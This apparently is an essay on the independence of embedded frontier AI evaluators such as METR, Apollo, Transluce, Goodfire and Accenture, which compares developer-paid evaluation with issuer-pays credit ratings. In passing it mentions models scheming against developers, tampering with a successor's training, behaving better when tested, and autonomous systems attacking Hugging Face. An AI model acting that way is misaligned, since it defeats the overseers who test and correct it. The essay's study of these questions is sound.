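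AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, published the open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), in which more than 100 signatories ask developers not to make any reward depend on an evaluator's findings. They separately ask for funding arrangements that would leave evaluators confident of keeping their money after an unflattering report, a request that would be unnecessary if a flat fee solved the problem.

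In November 2026 OpenAI chose Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for its first embedded assessments, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that neither it nor its staff will accept payment for the six-week project. OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices, infrastructure and temporary workspace. Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, including how well they detect deception and manipulation.

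Apollo Research specialises in studying whether models scheme against their developers. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI, examining whether training rewards a model for undermining human control and whether anyone would notice if it tried. METR plans to assess misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI has provisionally agreed to a second METR assessment, covering its monitoring systems. It is unclear whether OpenAI pays Apollo and METR for these projects, though its general policy means it would have offered payment.

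In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. With that much funding, it has little reason to bend a report for one developer's fee. Its donors may have their own interests, and *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that evaluators' funders and staff overlap too much with the AI industry. But influence through donors and staff is a different mechanism from issuer-pays.

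Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, has an unusual role among the four. OpenAI, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), says that Goodfire will use its own platform to monitor and debug training, and that its findings are meant mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, comments that this looks a lot like contract work.

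If OpenAI pays Goodfire to find faults in its training, the fee may do less harm than a bond issuer's fee to a rater. A bank that paid for an AAA grade wanted to show it to investors, and a false AAA served that purpose as well as a true one. A developer that pays someone to find faults in its training wants to know about them so it can fix them. The fee would become a source of bias if OpenAI later cited Goodfire's work to the public as evidence that a model was safe.

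### Commercial testers

A commercial firm such as Irregular cannot fund itself through donations as a nonprofit can. It needs customers, and the obvious ones are the companies with frontier models to test. OpenAI promises both commercial and nonprofit assessors that their pay never depends on results, but a commercial firm will usually find it harder to turn down the money or do without the next contract.

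Apollo Research has moved closer to this group. In January 2026 it announced that it was leaving its nonprofit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a company that may make profits but has a stated public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). One reason it gave was growing market demand for its research and evaluations, which it said it would struggle to meet as a nonprofit. It also set up governance rules meant to keep it to its mission.

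An evaluator with paying customers can hire more people and examine more models, and if it doesn't depend on any one customer, it can afford to lose one. But this growth also gives Apollo revenue to protect and a larger staff whose salaries depend on that revenue.

### Free computing

Payment in kind is often harmless. Testing a frontier model can require long, expensive runs. If the developer lets the evaluator run the model for free, and the evaluator uses the whole allowance on the test, the evaluator ends up no richer. The same is true of the devices and workspace OpenAI provides to Transluce, which Transluce needs only for the assessment.

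Credits that the evaluator can spend on something else are closer to income. Suppose a developer gives $500,000 worth of credits for a test that uses $400,000. If the evaluator may keep the rest for its other research, it has in effect received $100,000. The leftover credits may cost the developer less than that, because the list price of running a model can be well above what the developer spends to run it.

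Even the harmless kind of support, such as free computing, can make an evaluator somewhat dependent on the developer. If the developer stopped providing it, an evaluator that had built its whole programme around it would have to find the money elsewhere and might have to cancel work. Raters had no comparable worry, because reading a prospectus costs little. Still, the temptation is weaker than the one Moody's managers faced, because the evaluator would need the money to continue its work and nobody could pay it out as a bonus.

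### Business on the side

Raters sold advice as well as grades. A company could, for example, pay a rater to tell it how a planned takeover would affect its rating. Selling advice creates a conflict of interest. A rater that wants the advisory work has a reason to please the client, even if its fee for the rating is fixed, and a rater whose advice the client has followed later grades the result of its own suggestions.

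Accenture's other business with Anthropic is much more extensive than that. In December 2025, nine months before the evaluation deal, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture. About 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude, and tens of thousands of its developers would get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Stanciuc reports that Accenture's deployment of the tool has since become the largest.

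Being a customer need not make Accenture lenient. It can take its money elsewhere, and because its own programmers use Claude every day, it has good reason to want to know Claude's faults. The joint business group is the more serious problem, because Accenture uses it to sell other companies services built around Claude. If Accenture's evaluators publish alarming findings about Claude, their colleagues may find those services harder to sell. Rating agencies that advised bond issuers, by contrast, did not usually sell the bonds they rated.

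The AI Evaluator Forum's letter, published on the same day as the Accenture announcement, calls for embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers. It is hard to see how Accenture could meet that condition. Anthropic's own requirement, that an evaluator not depend on it financially, is easier to meet, since a consulting firm with clients in many industries could survive losing one, but such a firm could still value Anthropic's business highly.

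Other evaluators sell products related to what they test. Apollo has a separate team that builds tools for monitoring AI agents, and it advertises a product called Watcher on the page announcing its work at OpenAI. Goodfire's assessment uses the platform that the company sells. These products give the evaluators a reason to please developers who might buy them.

They may also give Apollo a reason to be too harsh. An alarming report could increase sales for a company that sells monitoring, because people are more likely to buy it if they believe unmonitored AI agents are dangerous. Credit raters had no such motive, because they did not sell protection against default. Whether Apollo is more tempted to be lenient or harsh would depend on whether its buyers are mostly frontier developers or the much larger number of companies that use AI agents.

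The most direct tie between a developer and an evaluator would be ownership. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour. But an evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with a developer that might one day pay its owners billions, and that incentive would not appear in a contract for a particular assessment.

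### Where issuer-pays fits and where it does not

The table shows the arrangements for the evaluators discussed above. "Open" means it is unclear whether the developer pays for the assessment.

| Evaluator | Developer | Payment for the work | Other business or support | Resemblance to issuer-pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Anthropic | Yes | Large Claude customer, and sells services built on Claude | Close |
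| Goodfire | OpenAI | Open | Sells the platform it uses, and reportedly turned down a purchase offer | Partial, since the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own use |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Open | Sells agent monitoring | Partial |
| METR | OpenAI and Anthropic | Open | About $71 million in funding commitments | Weak |
| Transluce | OpenAI | None | Free computing, devices and workspace | Very weak |

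Accenture is the closest match to the raters that bond issuers pay. Its position is worse than theirs in one way, because it earns money from selling the product it examines, but better in another, because Anthropic has also given METR deep access and METR will publish its own risk assessments. If Accenture overlooked something that METR then reported, people would notice, just as a low rating from Egan-Jones could make a high one from S&P look suspicious.

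This safeguard works only if the two evaluators address the same question. Egan-Jones and S&P graded the same firms on scales that anyone could compare. If Accenture tests safeguards while METR studies how a model behaves in training, their findings may not conflict even if one or both are badly wrong. The Forum's signatories ask developers to embed several evaluators and let them say openly where their conclusions differ, but those differences will be informative only where the evaluators' work overlaps.

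For the same reason, nobody can yet do for AI what Jiang and colleagues did for bonds. Their study needed many securities, two raters paid by different parties, and a date on which one rater's source of payment changed. AI evaluators have examined few frontier models and don't use a common scale. The belief that developers' fees will make AI evaluators lenient therefore rests on the incentives and on evidence from the bond market, where fees had an effect mainly when a lot of money depended on a doubtful case. A frontier model with billions of dollars in expected sales and a risk that no one knows how to measure seems to be such a case.

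## What does it change that many evaluators are nonprofits or public bodies?

Moody's was a listed company during the mortgage boom, so its shareholders gained from the extra fees that lenient ratings brought in. METR and Transluce are nonprofits with no shareholders, and the UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department. Economists have a theory of why such organisations might be more honest, and it fits AI evaluation because readers can rarely judge an evaluation's quality themselves.

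### Why having no owners may help

A nonprofit may make a surplus but may not distribute it to the people who control it. In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise*, the law professor Henry Hansmann (1980) called this rule the nondistribution constraint and argued that it is most useful where buyers cannot check what they are buying. For example, someone who pays a charity to feed strangers overseas never sees the food arrive. A company with owners could deliver less than it promised and keep the difference. A nonprofit's managers would have less reason to do so, because they could not keep the money.

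In *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs*, the economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer (2001) modeled this idea formally. Nonprofit managers can still benefit from a surplus through perks, such as a better office or a lighter workload, but a dollar of perks is worth less to them than a dollar of cash. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cutting corners saves $100,000 and the person in charge would pay $50,000 to avoid the guilt. An owner who keeps the $100,000 would cut corners, but a nonprofit manager who values perks at 30 cents on the dollar would gain only $30,000 and so would do the work properly.

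It may seem that the nonprofit form simply lowers g, the gain from leniency in the reputation condition. But managers cannot take home future surpluses either, so the value of staying in business (V) falls by the same proportion, and the comparison between gain and loss comes out as before. The form matters only if the managers also care about something other than the organisation's money, such as the truth or their own good name. If k is what a dollar of surplus is worth to them, L is the expected loss from the reputation condition, and m is the personal cost of being dishonest, honesty pays when

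k · g ≤ k · L + m, which is the same as g ≤ L + m/k

In the invented structured finance case, g was 3 and L was 1.31. An owner, for whom k is 1, stays honest only if m is at least 1.69. A nonprofit manager with a k of 0.3 needs an m of only 0.51. If m is zero, the nonprofit behaves like the company. The nonprofit form therefore gives scruples more weight but does not create them. It may also attract people who have them, since anyone who mainly wants to get rich from AI can earn far more at a developer.

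The factor k applies only to money that passes through the evaluator's accounts. If a developer offers an evaluator's employee a job, the employee receives the whole salary. Nonprofit status doesn't reduce the value of friendships and invitations either. It also doesn't make a false verdict about a catastrophe easier to detect if the catastrophe never happens.

A nonprofit evaluator can still charge fees. Apollo Research was already asking clients to pay a fair market price when it published *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), two months before it announced that it was leaving its nonprofit sponsor. However, it refused fees that depended on the result and kept staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation.

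### Nonprofit and public raters in credit

After the mortgage crisis, several people tried to take the profit motive out of credit ratings. In 2012 the Bertelsmann Foundation, a think tank in Washington, proposed an international nonprofit agency that would rate governments' debt. An endowment of $400 million would fund it, and a separate council would keep the donors separate from the analysts. The foundation published trial ratings of several countries, but the agency never opened. At a return of 4 per cent, the full endowment would have yielded $16 million a year, less than a fortieth of Moody's net profit in 2007.

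The economist Jin-Chuan Duan started the Credit Research Initiative at the National University of Singapore in 2009 to provide credit ratings as a public good. It publishes free default probabilities for listed companies worldwide and updates them daily. Its statistical model uses share prices and company accounts, which a new collateralized debt obligation (CDO) does not have, so it could not have replaced the rating agencies in the market where they failed.

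Even for company bonds, a free and accurate default probability could not easily push out the big three. A fund that may hold only bonds rated investment grade by S&P or Moody's cannot use a figure from Singapore instead, so a company that wants to sell bonds to that fund still has to buy the rating. The Banque de France, the French central bank, has avoided this problem by using its own ratings of French companies to decide which loans to accept as security from banks. A public rater seems able to last if somebody important has to use its ratings.

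Unlike in credit rating, nonprofits such as METR were among the first AI evaluators, so they had no established firms to displace. But they have to raise money from donors to grow, so they may find it harder than a firm like Accenture to keep up with demand for evaluations.

### METR's money and its rules

METR's listed donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), people from the trading firm Jane Street, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR says it has taken no funding from AI companies, although it uses a lot of free access to their models. It also refuses donations made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction. In an earlier appeal for funds, it was open to such donations if they did not come from senior decision-makers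 and made up less than half of its funding.

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows donations from employees of AI companies, which METR now forbids. In 2025 Transluce received 32 per cent of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations. These figures are public because Transluce has promised to disclose them every year. They do not clearly suggest that Transluce will be lenient in its current assessment of OpenAI. If it wanted to please Anthropic employees, its biggest group of donors, it might be harder on OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival.

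METR also has a conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes. Staff record every potential conflict of interest for the people working on an assessment, and what each person contributed. They then ask whether a reasonable outsider who knew this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR says it publishes any conflict it cannot remove. This test covers friendships, which a list of forbidden shareholdings would miss, but METR's own staff apply it.

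### A critical review

The best evidence about METR's independence is how it has treated a developer's claims. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on its models, including Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest. One section argued that these models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed that section and published its findings in May.

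Anthropic's models had already done so well on most of its tests of autonomous work that the tests were no longer informative. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults in this evidence:

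- The lowest answer that staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Somebody who put the chance at 40 per cent would have given the same answer as somebody who put it at zero, so the survey could not show that the risk was very low.
- Five people at first gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, but did not do the same for those who had given reassuring answers.
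- Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.
- Even a model that cannot fully automate AI research might speed it up dangerously, for example by running all the experiments while humans choose the direction.

METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. METR ultimately agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible account of it automating a dangerous field of research.

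In the review, METR told readers that a leading developer had drawn a reassuring conclusion from weak evidence and had misreported one of its own survey results. This refutes the crudest charge against METR, that it approves whatever a developer writes. A rater that behaved like the credit rating agencies of 2006 would have had little reason to publish these criticisms.

But METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It had reached a similar conclusion in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model (METR, 2026). Although METR called several of the report's supporting claims weak and listed minor misbehaviour that Anthropic had missed, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". An honest evaluator would say this about a model that was safe enough, but so might an evaluator that wanted to look rigorous without harming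 the developer.

The less likely a captured evaluator would have been to publish the May review, the more the review should raise a reader's confidence that METR is independent. Suppose a reader thinks METR is equally likely to be independent or captured, and that an independent evaluator would publish such a review 50 per cent of the time. If a captured evaluator would publish one only 10 per cent of the time, the review raises the probability that METR is independent from 50 to 83 per cent. If a captured evaluator would publish one 40 per cent of the time, because such criticism does the developer little harm, the probability rises only to 56 per cent. A review that rejected a developer's conclusion shortly before a profitable release would be much stronger evidence of independence.

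The terms of the review also matter. A confidentiality agreement let Anthropic remove sensitive information and gave it a general right to block publication, though it did neither. If developers have such a veto, the reviews that get published may be the milder ones. Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly that this review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if it had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let developers redact reviews but not block them. It had much weaker rights in its early pilot work on GPT-4 and Claude. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* asks people not to describe that work as audits, partly because METR had no right to tell outsiders what it had found.

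### Evaluators that answer to ministers

Government evaluators do not need fees or donations, but they depend on politicians for their budgets and instructions. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would focus on crime and national security rather than bias or free speech. Four months later the American government renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

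Changes like these influence which questions an evaluator asks. Its reports may be accurate and still leave out a danger that ministers do not want to discuss. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) notes that CAISI works mainly on national security risks, under voluntary agreements with developers, and describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. At the time, industry sources were telling *The New York Times* that the administration had sidelined it.

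A government that wants AI companies to invest in its country may prefer that its evaluators not raise alarm about those companies' models, and it may welcome bad news about foreign models. In September 2025 CAISI reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek lagged behind American models in performance, cost and security. The finding may well have been correct, but it was also what an administration promoting American AI would have hoped for. An equally harsh report on an American company would have been better evidence of CAISI's independence.

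### Friends and future employers

METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some developers' staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes this statement and argues that it understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to withdraw, and Gyges thinks METR could not meet the same standard.

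Social ties can bias an evaluation even if nobody lies. Evaluators who know a developer's staff may find their explanations more convincing than a stranger would, and may be reluctant to accuse them of carelessness. But they may also hear about problems that nobody would mention to a stranger.

*Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) examined analysts who left credit rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. A higher grade before such a move could mean that the company had become safer, so the study compared the analyst's grades with those that other agencies gave the same company. If only the analyst raised the grade, the rise probably did not reflect better finances. The study found that analysts inflated the grades of their future employers before changing jobs, but not those of the other companies they covered.

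The hope of a better job can also make analysts more careful. In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2020) found that investment banks were more likely to hire structured finance analysts whose ratings were accurate. An analyst who might work for any of several banks therefore has a reason to build a reputation for good judgment. The danger of a biased rating is greatest when the analyst is rating a company that is about to offer them a job.

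AI evaluators often assess companies they may want to work for, because only a few companies build frontier models and those companies are also the obvious employers for anyone who can test them. A bond analyst who hopes to work for one company can still be honest about all the others they rate, but an AI evaluator may assess only three or four companies and be interested in a job at any of them. An embedded evaluator also spends weeks or months working beside people who may be hiring.

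One member of METR's team was talking to Anthropic about a job while METR assessed the company in the autumn of 2026 (Bak-Coleman 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*). Under AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, evaluators state only whether their staff work for the developer or its direct competitors during the evaluation, so METR could truthfully answer no. METR disclosed the talks, and its disclosures are Bak-Coleman's source, but a reader who looked only at the AEF-1 checklist would have missed them. The checklist also doesn't cover people who have just left a developer, whereas the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

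### Donors who may prefer bad news

A donor can influence an evaluator much as a paying client can, if the evaluator expects to need more money. As with clients, the influence is greater when one donor provides much of the funding. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress, received $22.7 million in general support from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. The same donor had given it $8.5 million in April 2025. Epoch can choose its own projects with general support, but it would have difficulty replacing a donor of that size.

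Several of the main donors to AI safety research are connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many of its members believe AI could cause human extinction. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to the movement.

Donors who believe this may give more to an evaluator whose results are frightening. In the reputation condition, g would then be negative, because a lenient verdict would lose the evaluator money. An evaluator may profit as much from exaggerating a danger as a rater does from ignoring one. Nobody can easily expose the exaggeration, because if no disaster happens, that is consistent with any risk below certainty.

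METR's reviews of Anthropic are some evidence against this kind of bias. METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but also said that it thought the risk was very low. An evaluator that wanted to frighten its donors could have left out that second judgment.

The same donors can have a financial reason to prefer good news. According to Anthropic's announcement of its first large funding round, in 2021, Jaan Tallinn led the round and Eric Schmidt took part. Tallinn is the main funder of the grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. METR lists both organisations among its supporters. If Tallinn and Schmidt still hold their shares, an alarming report about Anthropic could cost them money, even if they support METR because they worry about AI.

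### Are the evaluators independent?

Bak-Coleman considers such connections decisive. In this account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the organisations that checked oil companies. The public may have no good reason to believe that evaluators are honest, even if all of them are.

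Gyges adds that Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and that its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR has mostly cut its ties with Coefficient Giving, but Gyges says it received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR all along, but admits to having no proof. Another objection is that METR is far smaller than Anthropic, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands.

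Defenders of the evaluators can reply that few people know how to test a frontier model, and that most of them learned by working at developers or alongside people who did. A rule against all such ties would leave the work to people who might miss problems. Financial regulators hire from the banks they supervise for the same reason. The critics mostly document relationships and seldom show that those relationships made a verdict too lenient.

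The lack of known cases of bias proves little, because there is no second verdict to check the first against and a biased one could go unnoticed. The scarcity of expertise is a better argument, but it justifies hiring people from developers, not letting staff assess a company while they discuss a job there.

Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to examine its conflicts of interest and publish the result. METR would choose and pay its own examiner, as a bond issuer chooses and pays its rating agency, but a large accounting firm would have thousands of other clients and little reason to care whether METR hired it again.

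## How much power do a few developers have over those who test them?

A rater with thousands of clients can risk annoying any one of them. Around the time of the crisis, Moody's told its shareholders that it rated more than 10,000 companies, so losing a typical one would not have visibly changed its income. Mortgage securities came from far fewer sellers. In 2008 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission looked at 642 subprime mortgage deals for their *Summary Report of Issues Identified*, an account of what they found when they inspected rating agencies. Twelve banks had arranged 80 per cent of those deals, and 11 banks had arranged 92 per cent of 368 CDOs built from such mortgages.

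On average, each of those twelve banks arranged one in fifteen mortgage deals, enough business to give a rating agency reason to take a threat seriously. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), the final report of the Senate investigations subcommittee, quotes one such threat. A UBS banker who had heard that S&P's ratings might be five steps below Moody's wrote to S&P, "Gonna kill your resi biz" ("resi" means residential mortgages), and added that UBS might have to use only Moody's and Fitch for its CDOs.

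Frontier AI evaluators depend on a few clients even more than credit rating agencies do, because the field has only about half a dozen major developers.

### Did the biggest clients get better grades?

The evidence suggests that rating agencies did not favour important clients in the market for ordinary company bonds. In *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Ratings Agencies with Market Anticipation* (2003), the Federal Reserve economists Covitz and Harrison reasoned that an agency protecting a valuable client would delay downgrading it, so the price of the client's bonds would fall a long way before the downgrade. They found no sign of such delays for the agencies' most important clients, and concluded that concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest.

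Mortgage securities give a different result. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2012) compared securities that had the same grade but came from large and small issuers. If a grade means the same thing whoever the issuer is, investors should demand about the same yield. In the boom years of 2004 to 2006, they demanded higher yields from large issuers, on both AAA and lower-rated slices. The prices of large issuers' securities later fell further, and the difference was concentrated in securities issued in those three years. Investors apparently suspected, correctly, that large issuers were getting inflated grades.

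This is slightly comforting, because some buyers partly protected themselves. But a higher yield does not help a pension fund whose rules depend only on the grade. The large issuers' loans may also have been worse in some way the economists could not measure, in which case the raters missed something without favouring anyone.

In *Structured Debt Ratings*, Efing and Hau (2015) compared how each agency treated each issuer, using about 6,500 ratings by S&P, Moody's and Fitch. They converted the grades on all the slices of a deal into one number, the average yield that investors would normally want for such grades, so a lower number meant more generous grading. They then controlled for the deal's riskiness and for anything constant about the issuer, since an issuer that simply made good securities would do well with every agency. They found that an issuer received more generous grades from the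 agencies to which it brought more business. The favours were larger for very complex deals and for deals from the credit boom.

The cause could run the other way. If Fitch's model happens to suit one bank's loans, the bank will take more of its deals to Fitch without anyone at Fitch doing it a favour. Investors get inflated grades in both cases, but a rule against favours would prevent only the grades that were given as favours.

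### A good name with investors and a good name with issuers

In the reputation models discussed earlier, the rater has one audience, investors, who want accuracy. Sivan Frenkel's *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation* (2015) adds a second audience, issuers, who would prefer leniency, and the rater wants a good reputation with both.

This is possible because issuers can detect a rater's leniency before investors can. When a rater gives a high grade to a bad security, the issuer knows at once that the rater has been lenient, because it knows what is in the security. Investors see only the high grade until the security defaults, and even then they may blame bad luck. An inflated grade therefore improves the rater's private reputation for leniency immediately and damages its public reputation for accuracy later, if at all.

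The value of the private reputation depends on how often the same issuer comes back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a market will produce 120 more deals and two raters share them equally. If one rater does an issuer a favour, that issuer will give it three-quarters of its future deals instead of half. The risk of exposure costs the rater the fees from two deals on average.

Suppose a market will bring a rater 120 more deals. If they come from 120 companies with one deal each, leniency towards one company gains the rater a quarter of a deal, which is less than it stands to lose. If they come from six banks with 20 deals each, leniency towards one bank gains it five deals, more than twice what it stands to lose. With these numbers, the rater gains more than it loses by being lenient whenever there are fewer than 15 issuers.

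Frenkel's model explains why the same firms, with the same owners and the same way of charging, could be careful with company bonds and careless with mortgages. It also applies to AI better than most models of ratings do, because it requires a client that returns often, knows more than the public, and can reward a helpful examiner, but not a fee that depends on the grade. A developer usually knows where its safety case is weak, so it will notice if an evaluator leaves that part alone, while readers of the report probably won't.

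### Collecting opinions and publishing the best

When an issuer chooses which ratings to publish, the published ratings can be inflated even if the raters never do favours. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models a market in which every rater gives its honest and unbiased opinion, and the issuer looks at several opinions and discloses the most favourable.

Suppose a rater's grade is equally likely to be one step too high, exactly right or one step too low. A single grade is then right on average. If the issuer collects two grades and publishes the higher, the published grade is on average 0.44 of a step too high. If it publishes the highest of three, the average is 0.67 of a step too high. This hardly matters for a simple bond. But if the security is so complex that the raters' errors are three steps instead of one, publishing the highest grade inflates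 it by an average of 1.33 steps with two raters and two steps with three.

Issuers therefore gain most from shopping for ratings when honest experts disagree. More competition among agencies makes the problem worse because it gives issuers more opinions to choose from. Buyers could correct for shopping by marking down any security with grades missing, but in the model they don't. He, Qian and Strahan (2016), in *Does the Market Understand Rating Shopping?*, found that mortgage securities rated below AAA lost more if only one agency had rated them than if several had, which is some evidence that real buyers should have marked them down.

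Experts disagree about frontier AI at least as much as they did about CDOs, so a developer able to pick among finished evaluations could have wide scope to shop for a favorable one. In November 2025, OpenAI published extracts from its contracts for testing models before release. They required outside assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, and treated the assessors' own work and the terms of the agreement as confidential. A developer with such rights could commission three evaluations, approve one and leave the public unaware of the other two. No one has shown that OpenAI suppressed a report. The company says it reviews publications only for confidentiality and accuracy, and critical-minded groups such as METR and Apollo have published under this system.

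Since then, shopping for results has become harder. OpenAI named its four embedded assessors in November 2026, before they had found anything, so if a report never appears, people will ask why. A developer can still choose the questions by inviting outsiders to examine the parts of its work that it expects to look good.

### Six clients and a cap on income

One remedy for client concentration is to cap the share of an evaluator's income that may come from one developer. Miles Brundage, who runs an AI auditing institute, and colleagues discuss such a cap in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). Finance already has similar rules. An SEC rule bars a registered credit rating agency from rating securities for a client that supplied 10 per cent or more of its revenue in the previous year. The international ethics code for accountants requires extra safeguards when a listed audit client supplies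 more than 15 per cent of a firm's fees for two years running.

An evaluator that works only for frontier developers would break both the 15 per cent and the 10 per cent limits. If it had six clients paying equal amounts, each would supply 16.7 per cent of its income. It would need seven such clients to get below 15 per cent and 11 to get below 10 per cent, and there aren't 11 frontier developers.

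An evaluator could meet the caps by finding other income, such as testing chatbots for banks. Under the 10 per cent rule, six equal developers could together supply just under 60 per cent of its income. But the developers are not equal, and if the two largest each supplied 30 per cent of its frontier work and the other four 10 per cent each, frontier work could make up no more than a third of its income. The rule would then favour large consulting firms, for which frontier testing is a sideline, over the specialists who know most about it. Accenture, for example, could easily meet the caps despite its other business with Anthropic.

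A cap on fees would also not cover donations. Transluce, which received nearly a third of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees, would easily meet a limit on client fees. So would METR, which accepts no payment from AI companies. But METR still needs access to their models, which they provide free of charge. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its 15 model evaluations since 2023. METR carried out 12 of them in partnership with developers, and all 12 concerned models from OpenAI, Anthropic or both.

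### Access in place of the fee

A rating agency can grade a company that refuses to deal with it. Companies that sell bonds to the public must publish accounts, and agencies have long used these to issue unsolicited ratings. *The Washington Post* reported in 2004 that the German reinsurer Hannover Re had refused to pay Moody's for a rating in the late 1990s. Whatever its motives, Moody's rated Hannover Re anyway, cut the grade over the next few years, and in 2003 lowered the reinsurer's debt to junk.

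The rating agencies lacked this power in structured finance, where the banks held the detailed information about the loans. So in the market where the agencies failed, they depended on a few clients for data as well as fees.

AI evaluators are in that position for much of their work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a model's final version shortly before release is no longer enough. Some of the worst risks arise earlier, when the developer uses the model internally. A misaligned model might, for example, tamper with its successor's training. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where it runs the model. And a model may detect a test and behave better during it. In the summer of 2026, autonomous OpenAI systems attacked Hugging Face. Apollo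 argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

To study such things, an evaluator needs unreleased models, unedited chains of thought, training records and conversations with staff. A commercial tester that loses one paying client can look for another, but only OpenAI can show an evaluator how OpenAI trains its models. An evaluator studying that question depends entirely on OpenAI, no matter how many other developers it works with or who pays its staff.

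Anthropic seems to recognise the problem, since it says evaluators should be financially and operationally independent of the company they evaluate. But it is hard to see how an embedded evaluator could be fully independent operationally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes a METR team working in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment. If Anthropic sent the team home, METR would survive, but that work would stop.

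Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But a bank would break the law by locking out its supervisor, while Anthropic would only break a promise by locking out METR. Breaking that promise would embarrass Anthropic but wouldn't restore METR's access.

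### What the evaluators agreed to

The embedded evaluations of autumn 2026 show how much access evaluators could get just after developers had publicly promised it. METR had the widest access in its work at Anthropic. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce have narrower terms, which both evaluators have described in some detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
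|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Eleven weeks for the first assessment | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Whether models undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | "Employee-like", in Anthropic's description | Selected models, training records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
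| What the developer can keep out of the report | Any non-public information | Confidential information, and unconfirmed information from staff | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator can say about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions | What access it asked for, and what OpenAI declined |

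OpenAI has limited METR's first assessment to a single run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. According to OpenAI's description, which Mowshowitz quotes, METR can set its own priorities within that run and will see saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and alerts from OpenAI's monitors. Goodfire is harder to compare with the others because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own use.

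All of these projects are shorter than outside researchers have recommended. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, calls for continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every three months. In a six-week visit, an evaluator can judge how good a developer's tests are now, but not whether the developer keeps to its procedures when a release is late and the evaluators have left.

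### A report with its evidence removed

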